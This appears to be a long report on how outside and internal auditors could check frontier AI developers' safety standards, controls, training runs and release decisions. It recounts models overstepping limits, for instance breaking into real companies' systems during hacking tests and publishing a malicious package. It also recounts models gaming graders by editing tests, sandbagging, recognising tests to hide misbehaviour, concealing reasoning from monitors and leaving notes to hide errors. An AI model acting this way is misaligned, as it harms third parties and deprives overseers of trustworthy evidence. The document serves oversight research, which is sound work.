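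ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. Auditors can use it to check that someone is responsible for each risk and that managers review the system regularly. A company could do all this well and still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

The AI Controls Matrix is more detailed. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, auditors of software development obtain a full list of the models that the company built or changed during the audit period and compare it with the logs of training jobs, which could reveal a model that the company left out. The matrix is less specific about how well a control must work. Its control for filtering inputs requires the company to block or change harmful inputs "as necessary", in line with its own policies and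 the law. The auditor confirms that filters exist, that skilled attackers regularly test them, and that the company acts on the results, but the control doesn't specify what share of attacks the filters must stop. Anthropic's promise about its classifiers is vague, but it does set a baseline.

AIUC-1 relies more on testing the product. Companies that want the certificate must have outsiders test, for example, whether an agent resists attacks, produces harmful outputs or misuses its tools. The standard was written for agents that businesses buy, so it covers little of what a developer does with unreleased models.

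An auditor could combine these standards, such as by taking the list of dangers from the EU code and the security controls from the matrix. But none of the four outside standards sets the most disputed number, the maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers not for a figure but for "a strong argument" that their systems are safe.

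### Why standards go out of date

A criterion that names a particular test can become outdated within months. When the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them.

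If a developer had promised in July 2025 to strengthen its security once a model solved half of these problems, auditors could easily have checked the promise, but it would have worked only once. After that, every leading model would pass the mark, and the score could not be used to tell how much more dangerous one model was than another. A developer that treated a low score as proof that its model was too weak to be dangerous would have lost that proof within fourteen months.

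Anthropic has described a similar difficulty with its own evaluations. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But in a note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As tests saturate, auditors will increasingly have to review judgements rather than scores.

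Companies may also train their models to do well on a test they know in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against this kind of gaming. An auditor could keep the exact questions secret and replace them regularly while publishing what the test measures.

### When developers rewrite their own criteria

Anthropic made the largest change to its safety framework in February 2026. Its previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability.

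In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world may be less safe. The argument may be right, but the change leaves an auditor with less to test. Under the old policy, an auditor could check whether a model had crossed a threshold, whether the required safeguards were in place and, if they were not, whether the company had stopped.

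The clearest requirements in version 3.4 concern documents. For example, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports and share the full text with at least 200 employees. Anthropic also still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. An auditor could hardly check whether such a situation had arisen without knowing what competitors are building, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information either.

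Smaller revisions can also matter. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay that October and extended the interval to six months in the new version of its policy. Anthropic explained that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is reasonable, but an outside auditor would have recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged.

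The threshold for automating AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. Version 3.0 referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall progress of AI capabilities. This standard is demanding because it requires two years of normal progress in one. In the company's example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

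Both clarifications excluded readings under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner, so an auditor might suspect the company of moving the threshold to avoid meeting it. The revisions did not let Anthropic avoid it for long, however. In November the company told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had also read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Outsiders still had to read the wording closely to follow what was happening.

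An auditor can limit the problem of policy changes during the audit period by judging each month against the version in force at the time and listing every change in the report. This would take some work when revisions are frequent. Anthropic, for example, operated under six versions of its policy between 1 February and 31 July 2026. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes a record of each change, which an auditor can use.

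### Ways of revising a standard

One solution is to keep the criteria stable and change only the tests, so that an auditor or a company can adopt a better test within days. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to adapt their procedures to the best practice at the time of the audit. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its evaluations in advance and instead required evidence that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

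Whoever chooses the test may choose an easy one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how a company can grade itself. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its filters at least as well as all the outsiders who take part in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting weaknesses. It would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". In October it marked the goal as complete, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties from April to September. The result may well be correct, but Anthropic chose both the goal and the measure.

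Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define the measures themselves. Different auditors might then use different tests, which would make companies hard to compare and let companies look for a lenient auditor. When tests change, auditors could reduce this risk by running the old and new versions side by side once to see whether the new one is easier to pass.

Some other standards change on a schedule. The AI Underwriting Company updates AIUC-1 every quarter. ISO reviews its standards at least once every five years, so the regular review of ISO/IEC 42001 may not come until 2028. The EU's code of practice has no fixed revision date under the AI Act, and the AI Office is meant to encourage updates as appropriate. The slower processes give more people a chance to object, but most charities, unlike large companies, cannot afford to send staff to committee meetings for years. A quarterly schedule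 keeps up with the technology better but gives more power to whoever drafts the updates. A year-long audit would also span at least four versions of a standard updated that often.

Revision can instead follow an event, such as a new capability or a serious accident. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it had to move up to a new set of safeguards. This makes more sense than waiting for a date, because the standard changes when the danger does. But the company usually decides whether the event has happened. Under version 3.4, for example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so a slow or reluctant determination delays everything that follows. An accident that outsiders can see, such as the July break-in at Hugging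 Face, is harder to overlook. Letting the auditor or a regulator start a revision would help with the less visible cases.

Standard-setters can also issue interim guidance on how to apply the existing text. The PCAOB needs the SEC's approval for a new auditing standard, but its staff can publish guidance without it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI, which could work at private-sector speed while the government kept the final say over its standards. Guidance can appear within weeks, though it may change what a rule means without the debate a formal revision would get. At Anthropic, the officer in charge of the policy makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In 2024 the company disclosed that it had replaced a test named in the policy with one it considered stronger, but had not updated the policy, which arguably required an update. If companies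 published such interpretations when they made them, with a date by which the board must adopt or reject them, auditors would not have to discover them later.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed that governments set the outcomes developers must achieve, while licensed private regulators compete to write and apply the methods. For example, a government might require that a model not significantly increase a beginner's chance of making a biological weapon. One private regulator might test this with laboratory trials and another with expert questioning, and either could change its method without waiting for new legislation.

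The AI governance nonprofit Fathom supports a related voluntary scheme that would give participating developers partial protection from legal liability. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that independent verifiers could keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed". He notes that private regulators could impose meaningful penalties under Hadfield and Clark's version, whereas under Fathom's a verifier could punish a developer only by cutting off the verifier's own income.

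Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency hesitated to give the top rating, a bank could go to another. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten them. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price. Customers might not object, since many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not customers.

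Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. A government could restore some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers whose tests find problems that others miss.

The government would also have to notice when a verifier's methods were too weak. Officials can count fires to check on building safety, but a careless verifier of catastrophic AI risks might work for many years without a disaster, and its record would look the same as a careful one's. The government could repeat a sample of the tests itself, but it would then need many of the technical experts that the scheme was meant to spare it from hiring.

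## How would auditors test internal controls?

As in a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, an auditor would test whether each internal control was designed well and whether it worked throughout the audit period. The table shows both tests for four controls that a frontier developer might have. The details are invented, and a real company would set its own.

| | Release sign-off | Isolation of test environments | Access to model weights | Escalation of incidents and staff concerns |
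|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A dangerous model goes on sale because nobody senior weighed the test results | A model under test attacks real computers | A thief or an employee copies the weights | Managers never hear of a problem, or bury it |
| Control | Two named executives read the safety results and approve each release | Staff confirm before every test that the machines cannot reach the internet | Only accounts with a current need have access, and two managers approve each copy | Staff report serious problems within 24 hours and can go directly to the board |
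| Test of design | Check that at least one approver does not answer for the launch date | Look for every path out, including on partners' machines | Trace every route to the weights, including automated accounts | Check that nobody can close a report about themselves |
| Test of operation | Match every release to its approvals | Try to reach an outside website from the test machines | Compare the accounts on several dates with approvals and staff records | Follow selected reports to their outcome, and submit a test report |
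| Evidence | Release log, dated approvals, test results | Network logs, records of the checks | Account lists, copying logs, dates when staff left | Incident records, board minutes, confidential interviews |
| Exception | A release went live before the second approval | A test ran without the check, or with an open connection | A former employee's account still worked | A serious report waited three days |

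An auditor can easily check that someone signed off on a release, but the signature proves little about whether that person reviewed the evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that approvals for deploying a model are documented and tied to particular roles. An auditor could also compare when the approver received the test report with when they signed. If an executive approved a release four minutes after receiving a 90-page report, the auditor would ask what he had read before signing.

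An auditor can audit the security of model weights without seeing them, but she needs a list of the accounts that can reach them. The list should come directly from the computer system, because a manager's list may leave out forgotten accounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customers' data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. An auditor could test the block by trying to send a large, harmless file from a cluster to an outside address.

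Channels for staff concerns are harder to test, because a log with no safety concerns in six months could mean that staff had none or that they were afraid to speak. The auditor can choose interviewees without their managers knowing, and compare the later careers of people who raised concerns with those of their colleagues. Employees would also need permission to share confidential information with a periodic auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share such information with METR for an investigation.

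### A worked case: Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models had internet access, although their prompts stated that they did not.

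In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

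The isolation of the test environment was the control that failed. Anthropic was using environments from an outside firm, Irregular, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew that the internet connection was open. Anthropic later wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Its monitoring did not make up for this because, for most evaluations, the company only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

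A Type 2 auditor would have started by asking for records of the network check before each evaluation. If the company had no such check, she would have reported a design flaw without testing further. If it had one, documents and interviews would probably have misled her, because the prompts stated that there was no internet access and staff at both companies believed it. Reading 25 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed would have given her about a one in a thousand chance of picking one of the six in which a model broke in. But she would have found the problem in seconds if she had tried to open an outside website from one of the affected machines.

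She would also have needed access to Irregular's environments. A carve-out that excluded Irregular's controls would have left her with nothing to test. A report on January to June 2026 would have come out after the break-ins, so only an earlier audit could have prevented them, and only if the gap already existed then.

The same case would have tested Anthropic's incident response. The company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. It found the three incidents by the next day, notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Those intervals are short, but the earliest incident dated from April. A rule that measures response time from detection would not count those months, and a company that never looked for incidents could have a perfect record. The auditor should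 therefore also report the time from each incident to its detection.

### What the auditor would have missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, three months before the earliest incident in the July disclosure. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. An auditor who drew a sample from the company's first list of transcripts could not have found the January incident. Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing the company's list with records kept for other purposes, such as partners' bills and the logs of requests to each model.

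A network test would not have helped against other kinds of failure. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Auditors testing an isolation control would have recorded no exception. A simple connection test would also have missed the flaw that OpenAI's models used to escape, because nobody knew about it at the time.

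A controls auditor would also have missed the models' behaviour. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of this explanation, and it now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

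Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A competent controls audit might therefore have protected the affected organisations but also left Anthropic unaware of how recklessly its model could behave.

After the break-ins, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and several of them would make good audit criteria. Partners should verify the network configuration before every evaluation and have the model try to escape from the environment under close human supervision. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target often tries another way. In their prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access. An auditor could check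 all of these from records and repeat some of them. Others are vaguer, such as the advice that partners should "ideally" test for escapes "at length".

Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate the incidents, with an option to extend. METR published a report on the company on 5 November, but that report covers how AI speeds up Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

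### Why examine the whole company?

An auditor who looked only at Anthropic's public products would have found none of this. Brundage and colleagues identify four kinds of abstraction error, and the break-ins help explain them.

Auditors could misjudge a company by testing only its safest system. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, but it had switched those safeguards off for the tests to measure what the models could do. An auditor who tested only the public version would have seen the safeguards block attacks and might have concluded that Anthropic's models could not attack anyone.

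Auditors can also overlook configuration drift, meaning changes to filters, tools, prompts or routing that make the running system differ from the audited one. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found misconfigured environments that models had used, though none of this led to a break-in to outside systems. An auditor who reads only the approved plan will miss such settings, whether they were wrong from the start or changed later.

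Test conditions that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. A company may have good reasons to test a model without its filters, to make an exercise realistic, or to connect a test machine to the internet. At Anthropic, all three were present along with a prompt saying the model was offline, and the model attacked real companies. An auditor who checked each condition separately could have approved them all.

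The last error is to assume that a company with strong product security also protects its research. In early April, Anthropic prioritized a company-wide security effort over other work and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### Internal audit

An outside auditor who visits once or twice a year cannot keep watch over all of a developer's internal controls. Banks and listed companies commonly also have an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI developer could set one up. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the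 company manages systemic risks adequately, and an internal audit team could fill that role.

Auditors could examine models, the systems around them, or the company's governance. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and the audits can delay a release. Audits of systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid for longer and need fewer AI specialists. They can show whether staff would notice an attack on the model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest, because they consist mostly of interviews and document review, but they are also the easiest to pass with good paperwork alone. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited known weaknesses that it had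 not fixed.

The company can staff the audit team with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive records without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about how the company works. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive employed by the company, who brings in specialists when needed. This seems sensible for weight security because it limits how many outsiders see the details. Engineers who join the team should wait before auditing controls they recently helped to design.

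In other industries, internal auditors typically examine high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits governance and stable systems. For models and fast-changing controls, they suggest more frequent audits, with automated checks where possible. After an incident, the team could carry out a special review in six to eight weeks, though it would give only limited assurance. Anthropic's first search was much faster, finding three incidents in two days, but it missed one.

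The chief audit executive should report directly to the board, which approves the audit plan. An audit executive who reported to the head of product would have to criticise the person who decides their pay. Reporting to the board helps less if the board defers to the chief executive, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

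In financial auditing, an external auditor may rely on internal auditors' work if they are competent and objective and follow a systematic method. She repeats some of their tests, makes the most important judgements herself, and remains fully responsible for her opinion. The same rule would suit safety audits. An internal team could match 400 releases to their approvals, and the external auditor could recheck 40 of them. But internal auditors work for the company, so she should decide for herself whether it was right to release a dangerous model, or whether executives suppressed a warning.

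### Cost and box-ticking

Examining a whole company takes many people. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team access like that of employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a response from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. An auditor with a fixed list of controls has a narrower job than METR's researchers, but Krell's objection applies to any small team that claims to have covered the whole company. Every interview and request for records also takes time from the engineers who run the safeguards.

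Auditors are a security risk as well. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information, and it treats both incidents as near misses. An auditor who held a detailed description of a developer's defences would be a more valuable target. She can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers, for a limited time and under supervision. Gomez and colleagues say that if the developer refuses even that, an internal auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain what she could not see. An external auditor could do the same.

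Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". This can happen even when the staff filling in the forms are honest. If a form had asked Anthropic and Irregular whether the test environment was sealed off from the internet, both would probably have answered yes in good faith, and the auditor would have filed the form as evidence. An auditor with a limited budget would learn more by testing ten controls herself than by collecting signed forms for a hundred.

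The auditor should also keep some time for questions that are not on her list. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested how its models behave in a hacking exercise that gives mixed signs of whether it is real and cannot be solved within its limits. An auditor who worked only from the company's existing tests would not have thought to ask for such a test.

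## How would auditors examine training and deployment decisions?

A developer decides whether to go ahead with a model when it starts training, when it lets its own staff use the model, and when it releases the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says that a model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. An auditor can check the company's claims at each stage against its records.

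Suppose a developer trains Model K from March to May, gives it to staff in June and releases it in August. The model first learns from a huge amount of text. Many of the decisions that matter for safety come afterwards, in reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a computer program, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, the company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints.

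### The decision to start training

A developer's first claim is that it had good reason to begin training. OpenAI made such a claim in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", or evidence that the model does what people intend. An auditor could check whether approval came before the run started by comparing the date of the eventual approval with the run's first entry in the computing cluster's log. Judging whether the evidence was good enough would be harder, unless the company had written down in advance what results it would accept.

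The auditor also needs to know whether the company has disclosed every large training run. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, which would let them compare the total with the amount used by the disclosed runs. For example, a developer with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the disclosed runs used 38 million, the other 5.2 million could have kept about 2,400 chips busy for the whole period. Idle machines, crashed jobs and customers' requests might explain all of it, but the auditor should ask. She should take the total from the cloud provider's bills or the electricity meter, which the company cannot easily alter.

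This kind of accounting catches only large omissions. An engineer might be able to strip out a model's safety training with 64 chips in two days, which is about 3,000 chip-hours, or 0.007% of the total. The totals would also match if someone had labelled a training run as a test, so the auditor has to inspect some of the jobs to see what they ran.

### Evidence from the training run

The developer might next claim that Model K never schemed, meaning that it never pursued its own goals while hiding them from the company. Tests of the finished model may not settle this. Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, explains in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a finished model can escape detection if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and nobody can make sense of its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might be clumsier or more open. Apollo thinks scheming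 is likely easier to detect during training, though it is very uncertain about this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example of what training records can reveal. OpenAI found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user.

The auditor would test a series of checkpoints, perhaps one from each week of training. The company could run the auditor's tests itself and return the transcripts, or it could let the auditor query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because it lets the auditor follow up on strange answers. Testing can happen while the company is still training the model, so it doesn't have to delay the release.

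The auditor would also look at the training data. A model might behave well in her tests but badly in its training exercises, where a grader may have rewarded the bad behavior. Apollo suggests examining the example answers that the model learned to imitate, then the exercises and graders, and finally the transcripts of the model's attempts. Each step exposes more trade secrets. To limit this, the company could run the auditor's search questions over the data and send back only the scores, though Apollo expects she would need some of the raw data to improve her questions. She could also ask for the transcripts behind a few scores she chooses, to check that the company reported them correctly.

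Auditors would need to examine changes to the graders separately. Suppose that in April Model K learns to pass programming exercises by editing the tests instead of repairing the program. The engineers could fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. Or they could leave the grader alone and train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, but then it might stop writing about cheating and continue to cheat. Apollo points out that each such fix can be reasonable, but many together become hard to distinguish from training the model to conceal its thoughts.

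Apollo wants developers to log every intervention of this kind and what prompted it. The auditor could compare that log with the version history of the graders' code, which the engineers need for their own work, and ask about any change missing from the log. She could then report how often the company intervened and why, but not whether it intervened too often, because, as Apollo admits, nobody yet knows how much intervention is too much.

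Auditors need accurate records to examine these decisions, and the model itself may be able to tamper with those records. METR warned in October 2026 that, as AI systems start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should treat the tools that record the systems' actions as critical to security. OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in storage that accepts new records but does not allow changes to old ones, which an auditor can test by trying to change an old record.

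### Internal use and release

Staff may use a model for weeks before the public can. The auditor can compare the date of the safety review with the date of the first employee request in Model K's log. She should also check which of the company's promises apply to internal use. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers released models, but covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

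To justify a release, a developer claims that the model's test results met its limits. The auditor needs the results, the limits, and proof that the developer set the limits before seeing the results. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 would make a good case to examine. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. An auditor would ask how much worse a result OpenAI had been prepared to accept, and whether GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, had met the same limits. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews are more than a formality, but it reveals little about the models that OpenAI did release.

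Auditors can often learn more from exceptions to a developer's rules than from the rules themselves. Suppose Model K's developer set a 2% limit on deceptive answers, the model scored 2.4%, and an executive approved the release anyway, arguing that a filter would catch the rest. The auditor would record an exception and ask whether anyone had tested the filter on deceptive answers. She would also check whether the company later raised the limit to 2.5%.

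### Repeating the developer's evaluations

The auditor should verify the 2.4% figure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer ran its own tests and whether they support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. Re-performance, or repeating the developer's tests, is confirmatory. If the developer ran 60 evaluations, the auditor might repeat the five on which the release depended and another five chosen at random.

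The auditor has to allow for chance when she compares her results with the developer's. Suppose the developer reports that Model K completed 12% of a set of 500 hacking tasks. If the auditor uses 500 new tasks of the same kind, her result will usually fall within about 4 percentage points of the developer's. A result of 15% would give her no reason to doubt the developer, but 20% would need an explanation.

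The auditor also has to copy the setup in which the model is used. OpenAI notes that evaluators used to treat models like chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer, but current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. A model tested without its usual tools may look much weaker than it is. Results also depend on how much the model reasons. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use resembles that, and capability evaluations at the highest. The auditor could confirm this from the test logs within a day. She might then repeat some of the safety evaluations at the highest setting, since OpenAI's don't cover it.

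Repeating a developer's evaluation exactly can reproduce a misleading result. METR (2024) raised the possibility that a developer might adjust a model so that it fails the evaluation's specific tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability. The auditor therefore needs tasks the developer has never seen, and time to try different prompts and tools or to retrain a copy of the model. If Model K solved 12% of the known tasks but 45% of equally difficult new ones, the auditor would have good reason to suspect tampering.

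### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Outside testers often work on a version of the model that is not quite finished. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its past assessments, including those of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4. The results apply to the released model only if the company changed nothing important after the test.

The auditor can compare the model she tested with the one running on the company's live servers by using a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight gives a different code. She records the hash of the model she tested, then computes it again on several live servers, which she picks without notice. If the codes match, the weights are the same.

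The tested and deployed model files may differ for an innocent reason, because companies commonly compress a model to make it cheaper to run. The auditor could then repeat the compression and check whether it produces the same file, or rerun her tests on the compressed version. If the company won't give her access to its servers, she could send the same few thousand questions to the tested copy and the public product and compare the answers. That would expose a substituted model but probably not a small change.

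A model with unchanged weights can still behave differently if its configuration changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted web search, longer inputs and new ways for customers to retrain a model among the significant changes that can follow a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit report list the conditions its conclusions depend on, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when one of its conditions no longer holds. For example, the report on Model K might state that its findings apply only to weights with a given hash, used only with the listed tools.

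### When models recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously, and it may also hide what it can do. Apollo found in September 2025 that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes deliberately underperformed. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had assessed before.

Suppose Model K recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The auditor will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, but the rate in real use, where the model detects no test, is 5%. If the company trains the model further and it learns to recognise 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.25%, while the rate in real use will still be 5%.

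OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training reduced the rate of covert actions by its o3 model in tests from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have affected these figures.

An auditor can ask for each result to include how often the model recognised that it was being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internal workings. They could then, for example, weaken the model's internal signals that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this recognition during training, with thresholds that block a run from going ahead. The auditor can also read transcripts of real use, where there is no test to recognise, though rare misbehaviour may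 not appear in them.

Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous. A writer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, quotes this conclusion and argues that developers overstate how reliable such assessments are.

### Safety cases, claims and open searches

Developers can bring these pieces of evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to apply it to decisions about developing and deploying AI. OpenAI set out its version on 29 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's version covers reinforcement learning but not internal or public use, according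 to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's argument is that it trains the model to behave as intended, contains it if that fails, and monitors it to catch what gets through. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Auditors should treat the document as a list of intentions until they have seen a completed case for a particular model.

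Apollo breaks the argument into claims that an outsider can investigate one by one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four that it is examining at OpenAI. They concern subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
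- The model has not attempted subversion while staff were using it.
- If a model did reason about subversion, the company would be able to detect it.

The claims support one another. If the last claim is false, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence, because the company might have missed an attempt. Apollo has also agreed to publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally vouches for the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to vouch for a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

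Under its October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments, METR would try to establish the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR wants its researchers to have roughly the same access as an employee studying the same questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI has accepted a narrower version, in which METR will examine one large training run and set its own priorities, looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

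Readers of a claim-based report know which questions the auditor answered, but the auditor may miss a danger that no claim covers. An open search can find such a danger, but if it finds nothing, readers cannot easily tell how much that means. A periodic audit could use fixed claims for the parts it repeats every year and set aside some weeks for a search like METR's.

### One claim, three possible findings

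An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows its own guideline that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. The company's monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If a grader penalized the model for suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, which would leave the monitors of little use.

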